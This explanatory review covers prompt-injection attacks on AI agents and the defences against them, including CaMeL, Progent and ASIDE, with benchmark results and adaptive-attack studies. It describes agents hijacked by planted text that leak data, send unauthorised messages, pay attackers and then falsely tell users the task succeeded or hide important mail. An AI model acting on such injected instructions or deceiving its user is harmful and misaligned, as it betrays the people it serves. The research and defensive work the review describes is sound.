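Suppose an attacker wrote the last email. An instruction to forward the whole inbox achieves nothing, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. An instruction to substitute the attacker's address may well make the quarantined model return that address. But the interpreter then holds the message because the recipient is unknown, and the attack succeeds only if the user approves the message.

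### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's protection does not depend on how well either model resists injection, so a more persuasive email does not weaken it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Shumailov, 2026) describes this protection as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of that plan the agent follows. If the plan is to accept meeting invitations and file everything else, an attacker may be able to write an email that is treated as an invitation, but cannot add a third option.

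The guarantee does not cover whether the content is true. If the user asks for a summary and an email contains instructions for the quarantined model to slant it, the user may receive a slanted summary. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that affect only text.

A policy can also permit a harmful action. In the reminder example, an attacker could name another of the user's trusted contacts, and the agent would write to the wrong person without asking the user. A misdirected reminder does little harm, but a payment policy that allowed transfers to any known supplier would also allow a transfer to the wrong one.

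The enforcement also has gaps. The system trusts malicious text if an attacker persuades the user to paste it into a request. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels that leak private information through the program's behaviour, such as whether it stops with an error, even though no tool call breaks a rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, so a value can keep a trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it.

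The guarantee also does not extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated, and a third sent messages. The first two agents correctly handled an instruction the researchers had planted in the database as untrusted data, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the coordinator as its user. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

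The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested the fix on their own version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, with five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and in none with the separate channels. Developers increasingly build products from several cooperating agents, so a company that protects each agent individually may have a weaker guarantee than it thinks.

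Blocking bad actions also does not stop an agent from exposing private data internally, for instance by copying it into a message to another agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses the two problems separately. Its software keeps sensitive documents in a protected store and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. To send an invoice, for example, the model needs a policy engine to approve the exact request, including the recipient. A separate program then checks the approval before retrieving and sending the document. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches and the program rejects it. In a test of leaks through final answers and internal messages, the share of cases with any leak fell from 94% to 3%. The summaries release some information by design, and an overly broad policy can still authorise the wrong recipient.

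### Rules that change during the task

OpenAI's Model Spec allows a user to tell an agent to work through a checklist in a colleague's email. A fixed plan cannot handle this. CaMeL's privileged model never reads the email, so it cannot plan the steps. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this case to explain its alternative. Progent lets the agent plan as it goes and checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as a permitted recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

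In one example of Progent's use, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes an initial policy based on this request, allowing only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes rules for three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

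The model that writes the rules also reads untrusted content, so an attacker can try to talk it into a looser policy. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval. The agent's powers can therefore shrink automatically but grow only with permission.

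On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate against an agent running on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. They approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so this result did not depend on the formal guarantee. The low rate came from a language model writing sensible rules, and a different model or a cleverer attack could change it. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. It was 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject suspicious requests. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which should reduce fatigue, but the experiment does not show how often an ordinary, busy user would wrongly approve one.

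Progent checks the inputs to a tool call but, unlike CaMeL, does not track where they came from. Like CaMeL, it does not protect the text of an answer. It also does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

### Tasks lost on AgentDojo

Most published measurements of how much these defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, which are an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. It pairs each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. It records the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack, and the share in which the attacker's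 goal is met. Ordinary code checks the final state of the inbox or bank account, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's published result that, with OpenAI's o3 model, its agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's scope succeeded. A seven-point loss seems modest in return for a guarantee. Ma and Schmid found a much larger loss when they ran several defences on the same AgentDojo cases, though their main comparison used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

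| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate, share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 31.5% |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 0.6% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 0% |

The two CaMeL results most likely differ because the models differ. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program for data it has not seen, which is hard for a weak model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same pattern on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which implies a drop of about 27 points for the other three. Better models lose less performance under this defence, so progress in training also strengthens the case for system-level security.

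Better models also make CaMeL's benefit harder to see. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-5.5 failed in all 949 cases without CaMeL. Judging by that result alone, a customer who added CaMeL would complete fewer tasks with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result does not show the model is immune, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests. CaMeL's guarantee is worth having against attacks that are not in the benchmark, but a benchmark of stored attacks cannot measure that benefit.

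### Tasks that need a new plan

AgentDojo also makes defences that fix a plan early look better than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. AgentDojo's simulated world contains few useful instructions from third parties, so a defence can ignore all such instructions with almost no effect on task completion. On the real web, a checkout page may tell a shopper to log in first, and an agent that ignores this cannot finish the purchase.

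AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, contains 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Each requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow. The average task takes seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Most defences either let attacks through or stopped the agent from working. According to an updated version of *DRIFT* (2025), CaMeL completed none of the tasks under any of the conditions tested. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because writing accurate rules becomes harder as the number of tools grows. Three of the AgentDyn researchers also developed DRIFT, a competing defence, which struck the best balance between security and usefulness in their tests, though they report that every defence did poorly.

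Coding agents pose a different difficulty because they write free-form commands rather than choosing from a list of tools. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, includes a version of Progent adapted to check such commands. This version cut the share of useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. A control modelled on CaMeL reduced useful work less but barely changed the attack success rate. Both were the researchers' own adaptations, and a version designed for the command line from the start might do better.

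### Computation, policies and attention

According to figures collected by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In their own test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the first policy and was called again after each tool call to check whether the policy needed changing. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that tracking information through an agent adds overhead, which makes the method less practical where users expect quick answers.

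Users must also write and maintain the security policies, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge, and Willison doubted that people would manage it. After two decades of work on application security, he had still not fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same problem for Progent, whose guarantee depends on the quality of its rules. People make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and having a model write them saves labour but gives the attacker another model to deceive.

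A strict policy needs many exceptions, and each exception either stops the task or interrupts the user. A loose policy interrupts less but blocks fewer harmful actions. The benchmarks run without real users, so they do not measure the approval fatigue that a strict policy causes.

### A first test with an adaptive attacker

Nearly all of these security results come from attacks that researchers chose before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this kind of testing made earlier defences, which relied on training or detection, look much stronger than they were. In June 2026 they set out a protocol for testing system-level defences against an attacker who knows how the defence works, and carried out a first run on Progent.

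Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks on their own system and found only marginal increases in attack success. The LaunchSafe team tested whether that held when a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They combined the first eight tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings with every attacker goal and repeated the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine part of the task so that the model writing the rules would add one permitting it.

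| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. This may mean that Progent is robust, but the researchers suggest that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to obey it. The counts are also small, with 17 successes for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one, out of 480 attempts each. In banking, the adaptive attack did better, succeeding eight times to the standard attack's four.

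The defence's effect on task completion is clearer than its effect on security. The share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task under attack fell from 45% to 27%. In the workspace setting it fell by about half, from 56% to 29%, although no attack there had succeeded even without a defence. The small model may have caused much of the decline by writing poor rules, since Shi and colleagues reported little or no decline with GPT-4o.

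Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that a program optimises with access to the model's internals, or attacks that reach their goal using only permitted actions. The second omission matters more for a system-level defence, because an attacker who knows that a bank agent may pay existing suppliers can look for a harmful payment that complies with that rule. They also left out CaMeL, stronger models and AgentDojo's travel tasks.

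### What reaches products

Controls used in products tend to be simpler than CaMeL. Willison has listed more than a dozen commercial assistants that researchers have shown can leak data through prompt injection. In almost every case the supplier quickly fixed the problem, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Blocking that route removes one of the trifecta's three conditions, but only after someone has found the flaw. The fix works for the supplier's own product, but it cannot protect a customer who connects the assistant to another tool that opens a new route.

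OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate customers, tells security teams that a valid login does not settle which actions an agent may take. It advises them to check on whose behalf the agent is acting and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. Progent enforces the same principle of least privilege, but here the customer has to decide on the limits.

Willison reported that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Auto mode asks users for permission less often, which reduces approval fatigue. But if a model decides which actions need no approval, the defence again depends on a model that an attacker might fool.

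Progent is easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL, which requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to two common agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, with a few lines of code. They also protected OpenHands, a coding agent, by routing its traffic through a separate program without changing the agent itself, although this method doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Blocking a route by which data could leave or asking for approval can be worthwhile without rebuilding the agent, but neither keeps the planning model away from untrusted text or records where a value came from. CaMeL does both, which makes its guarantee independent of the model's judgement.

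### Evidence that would settle the matter

To show that an enforceable design can keep a general-purpose agent useful, researchers would have to measure security and usefulness in the same experiment, on tasks that cannot be planned in advance. They would need to write the policies before seeing the test tasks, since rules tailored to a benchmark can look both strict and convenient. The attackers would know the policies and could try to do harm through actions the policies allow. The protocol from Narisetty and colleagues also counts how often the defence asks for approval. A convincing study would have ordinary users answer those requests over several weeks, include some malicious requests, and report how many the users approved.

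Some recent designs try to reduce the loss by helping an agent recover after a block. In many systems that track information, an agent that has read one sensitive or untrusted document carries the resulting restrictions for the rest of the task, until it can do almost nothing. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that offers the agent a permitted way to continue instead of stopping it. Agents completed between 64% and 91% of their work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. SecureClaw similarly responds to a blocked email by suggesting that the agent save a draft and ask for approval. APPA's results are encouraging, but they apply to the policies its designers chose for the test, and a company with different tools would have to write its own policies.

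The easiest informative experiment would be to run CaMeL on AgentDyn with the strongest current models. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for their main comparison of defences, and CaMeL's losses elsewhere shrank as models improved. If a stronger planner can anticipate enough branches to complete most of the tasks, CaMeL's score of zero was largely due to the model. If it still completes almost none, the problem is the design, because no planner can write a step that depends on an instruction it is not allowed to read.

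## The case that prompt injection can only be managed

Some attacks still work on models trained to resist them, and the strictest software controls stop agents from doing some of the work people want. Several security specialists conclude that prompt injection will never go away and that companies should treat it much as they treat fraud. Companies can make it rarer, limit or insure against the losses, and keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is too high.

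In an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C saw "a good chance" that developers would never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* compared the problem to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that "we know" that preventing the attack is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

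The first two statements are predictions, while Schneier's is a claim to knowledge and needs stronger support.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection works because the database parses the program's command and the visitor's text as one string. Parsing decides which parts are commands and which are values, so the visitor's text can end up as either.

Parameterised queries keep the visitor's text out of that step. If a shop's website lets visitors look up orders by surname, for example, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before it uses the surname. Even if the visitor types a valid command, the database only compares that text with the surnames on file.

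A language model has no such earlier stage. David C's example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The software cannot settle what the recruiter's instruction means before the CV arrives, because the model interprets both in the same calculation. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to respect the label, but David C describes this as overlaying a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not make it.

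Willison had the same worry in 2022. He knew how to prevent SQL injection, but with prompt injection he thought an attacker might still find wording he had not predicted, however many automated tests he ran.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". A developer should therefore assume that whoever writes the CV might gain direct access to every tool the model can use. The SQL comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to look for a single fix, and perhaps to buy a product sold as one.

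### The comparison with phishing

OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing and other tricks that persuade people to hand over money or passwords. In one demonstration, its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the Atlas agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The email misled the agent much as a phishing email misleads a person. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, but even such colleagues are sometimes fooled.

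People do have defences that models lack. In a January 2026 essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagined a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Almost any worker would refuse. Workers have instincts about what is normal, experience of whom to trust, and workplace procedures for unusual requests. They also tend to stop and ask a manager when something feels wrong, whereas a model usually just decides. Schneier and Raghavan attribute some of the models' weaknesses, including overconfidence and eagerness to please, to training, so developers could presumably reduce them.

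People can also be tricked into following malicious instructions. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. Companies that worry about fraud typically require a second signature for large payments and limit how much one employee can lose, so that deceiving one person does less damage. The management view recommends similar measures for agents.

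The comparison understates the risk in one respect, because a con artist has to deceive each manager separately, while an email that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands. A commenter on Schneier's July post pointed out that such an attack keeps working until the provider changes the model. Having so many copies fooled at once would also make the risk harder to insure, since insurers rely on most customers not making claims at the same time.

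But providers can also correct every copy of a model at once, faster than any employer can train its whole staff. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections, the company retrained the Atlas agent and sent the new version to all users.

### Imperfect, insecure or impossible

Arguments for managing the risk often combine three claims:

1. No defence is perfect.
2. Nobody can make current models secure.
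3. Nobody could make any possible model secure.

Prompt injection needs managing because of how often it succeeds. The possibility of success would not be enough, since nearly every security measure could fail. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key on the first try, but no company plans for it because the chance is one in 2^128, far lower than the chance that a prompt injection succeeds.

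The second claim has good support. Schneier (2025) stated a version of it in the title *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, and attackers have continued to break leading models since. The claim is also compatible with steady improvement. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote that AI systems had become much better at resisting injection over the previous few years.

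Only the third claim would make the risk permanent. In a January essay, Schneier and Raghavan called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but conceded that "we honestly don't know" whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel could be immune. In a post six months later, Schneier presented the general impossibility as known and linked to a paper. The first commenter objected that the paper was about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and that a different architecture might avoid the problem. Both objections are useful tests for the published impossibility proofs.

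### What the impossibility proofs establish

The jailbreak objection applies to *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which considers guardrails that block requests for forbidden information and uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some prompt will always evade them. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the proof in June 2026 as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

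The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits", where *n* is a large number. The statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many shorter programs. If a checker could prove it for some prompt, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print that prompt. Writing *n* into the program takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the program would be shorter than *n* bits, contradicting the proof.

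The argument shows that the checker cannot prove certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a guardrail can block the prompt without those facts. The theorem would apply equally to a guardrail that rejected every message, which would be useless but would let no attack through. Even for jailbreaks, therefore, the theorem does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. NIST's advice to keep searching for attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly is sensible without the proof.

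*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers only prompt-injection defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that such a defence cannot have three properties at once: similar prompts produce similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every output is safe. The proof assumes that prompts form a connected space, so that a safe prompt can be turned into an unsafe one without a jump. Because the defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged and cannot change its behaviour abruptly, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The theorem does not cover systems that reject suspicious prompts instead of rewriting them.

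The most relevant proof comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider a model's security decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Call the developer's instructions *s*, and let *u* and *u*′ be two untrusted texts that mean the same thing but differ in wording or encoding. If *C* is the model's pattern of security decisions, they require that

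*C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′)

An attacker should not be able to change a decision just by rephrasing or disguising a request. The proof that a standard model cannot guarantee this has three steps.

The first concerns whether the model can tell where text came from. A word such as "send" has the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Later layers add context, which helps, but Pant and colleagues assume that the representations of trusted and untrusted text still overlap. If the two sources are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

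½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.998, the classifier would be wrong once in a thousand times.

In the second step, they show that untrusted text enters the calculation that produces the security decisions, as it must for the model to read it. Finally, they argue that an attacker can disguise a request in unlimited ways, while training covers only finitely many. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

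This proves only that training alone cannot provide a guarantee, not that every trained model will fail. Pant and colleagues blur this difference when they conclude that the equation "fails" for a disguise the model never saw in training, since the model might still handle that disguise correctly. Their requirement also differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every malicious email, however the attacker worded it, would satisfy the equation.

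The theorem also does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose structure blocks untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, or systems such as CaMeL and Progent, in which outside software authorises each action. The proof supports David C's doubts about relying on training, but it leaves open whether a different kind of model could be secure.

### Giving instructions and data different marks

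Developers can try to build the missing boundary into the model. StruQ, an early attempt that Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts instructions and data in separate blocks marked with special tokens. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injection. SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping team, uses preference optimisation to train the model to prefer answers to the real instruction over answers to the injected one.

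Software can strip forged special tokens from incoming content. A harder problem is that models do not rely only on these tokens to identify roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces injection to how models identify roles such as user, tool and the model's own reasoning. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) summarised the finding that models learn to recognise each role by its usual style of text as well as by its tokens. An attacker can therefore imitate the style of a more trusted role without forging its tokens.

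Ye and colleagues, quoted by Willison (2026), found that removing the telltale style from their attacks, a change that people would hardly notice, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. They predict that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception. That condition limits the prediction to current models.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model represents text by giving each token one embedding when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. The software around the model chooses the embedding according to where the text came from, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can turn the email's tokens into instruction tokens.

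ASIDE produces the second embedding by rotating the first. It splits the list of numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The new embedding has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, which keeps the two versions distinct. The rotation adds nothing for the model to learn. Developers can apply the method to an existing model and then fine-tune it, without repeating the initial training.

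Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which taught resistance to attacks. They compared ASIDE with a standard version of each model, which used special tokens to mark instructions and data, as StruQ does, and a prompt that explained the difference between the two. The table shows the average share of indirect injections that succeeded. In the table, BIPIA and StruQ are sets of stored attacks.

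| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The standard models' results show that special tokens give little protection without StruQ's training against attacks. ASIDE lowered the attack success rate in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test, with almost no loss of usefulness, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On the in-distribution StruQ test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. ASIDE also helped less against direct injection, reducing the rate by about nine percentage points on two tests, by under three on a third and not at all on the fourth.

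To check that the new embeddings caused the improvement, the researchers gave injected text its ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injections almost twice as often.

ASIDE provides a way to mark token privileges, which contradicts one common argument that prompt injection can only be managed. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for.

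But marking a token as data does not force the model to treat it as data. In one of the ASIDE models, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. Standard models also separated the two reliably after several layers, yet they still followed injections. ASIDE models have to learn what the rotation means from a finite set of examples, so the third step of Pant and colleagues' argument still applies to them. The ASIDE experiments also used small models with no dedicated safety training, so they do not show how much the method would add to a leading model already trained against injections.

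Even a perfect way of marking text as data would leave some cases unsolved. ASIDE requires the developer to know in advance which text is data, and Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. When a user asks an agent to work through a checklist in a colleague's email, the email is data that the agent should partly obey. An email may also contain no instructions, only a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. People fall for that kind of fraud even though they know who gives them orders.

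### Building for a risk that remains

A developer who accepts this view starts with the worst thing an attacker could do with the agent's tools. David C recommends limiting the agent's access with ordinary software, and endorses the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the developer would give the stranger. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

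The developer should also expect some attacks to get through. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so David C suggests logging the agent's activity and investigating failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Filters for known malicious phrases offer little protection because attackers can reword the phrases endlessly. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, give it specific tasks, and check each confirmation request carefully. This passes some of the work back to the user, who may be no better than the agent at spotting an unusual request.

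A perfect benchmark score would not refute the view that prompt injection can only be managed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

An agent that met two conditions would disprove the claim that no possible model can be secure. First, its designers would have to prove that untrusted text cannot make it take an action the user has not authorised. Second, it would have to be useful enough to complete tasks like those in AgentDyn, which require following some third-party instructions and ignoring others. CaMeL meets the first condition for the actions it controls, but not the second.

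The practical case that prompt injection can only be managed could be refuted without a proof of security. Attackers who knew the defence would have to keep adapting to it for years, with enough money at stake to make the effort worthwhile, and still succeed so rarely that companies could remove their other controls without greater losses. A successful injection would then be like guessing an encryption key, which is possible in principle but too unlikely to plan for.

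## Whether the gains survive attackers who adapt

Researchers can imitate determined attackers, without waiting years for real ones, by letting an attacker see how a defence responds and try again. Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set usually do badly in these tests. The newest models may do better than their headline failure rates suggest, because many of the failures came from an older model.

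### Why replaying stored attacks can overstate security

A defence can score well on a fixed benchmark by recognising the style of the stored attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated bank. A user asked an agent to pay a bill in which an attacker had planted text to divert the money. PIGuard, an injection detector, removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. It deleted almost all of AgentDojo's stock injection, and the attack failed. An automated attacker then rewrote the injection so that no sentence looked like an instruction. PIGuard removed nothing, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

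A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. The stock injection worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so even a useless defence would have scored almost perfectly on that model.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the same problem in image recognition, where researchers have regularly broken published defences with variations on simple, known attacks. They consider tests of language-model defences worse than image-recognition tests were a decade ago. Most developers either reuse old attack texts or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

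### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, while RPO and Circuit Breakers were meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose the one they thought most likely to beat each defence:

- Gradient-based programs use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
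- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, receives a score for each and learns from the scores.
- Search programs keep the best attacks from each round and ask a language model for variations on them.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's stored attacks, and the MetaSecAlign paper reported 2%. The table shows the automated attackers' results.

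| Defence | Approach | Success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
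| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a hidden test task | every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced the kind of test its developers had used. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, whereas against MetaSecAlign the attacker had to make an agent take a harmful action.

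Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how much computing that would take. Their search program had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually would not. The results therefore show that the defences can fail badly, but not that an ordinary criminal would get past them. The researchers still recommend detectors as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attacks. They did not test system-level defences such as CaMeL.

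The study is evidence against training on a stored set of attacks, as StruQ does. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's training with GPT-Red, whose attacks improved as the defending models did. Work on images suggests that such training can produce real robustness, though only against the kinds of attack it includes.

On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nine months later, GPT-Red beat human red-teamers in OpenAI's own comparison. A test that uses only people or only programs may therefore miss attacks the other would find.

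### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the competitions behind the Gray Swan benchmark. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

Each participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a code comment. To win, the participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A successful attack makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing anything went wrong.

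Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2% of the total. Every model failed at least once, but Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

General ability explained little of this variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, yet Kimi K2 failed on 4.8% of attempts, little more than half Gemini's rate. Across all the models, the link between ability and robustness was weak and could have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a provider's training methods matter more, so customers cannot assume that a more capable model will resist injection better.

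The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes did not become rarer over time, even for Opus 4.5, as they would have if participants had been using up a model's few weak points. Part of the steady rise came from participants reusing attacks. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

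Attacks also transferred from one model to another. The organisers collected 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and ran them against the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat a strong model therefore has a good chance against a weaker one without practising on it.

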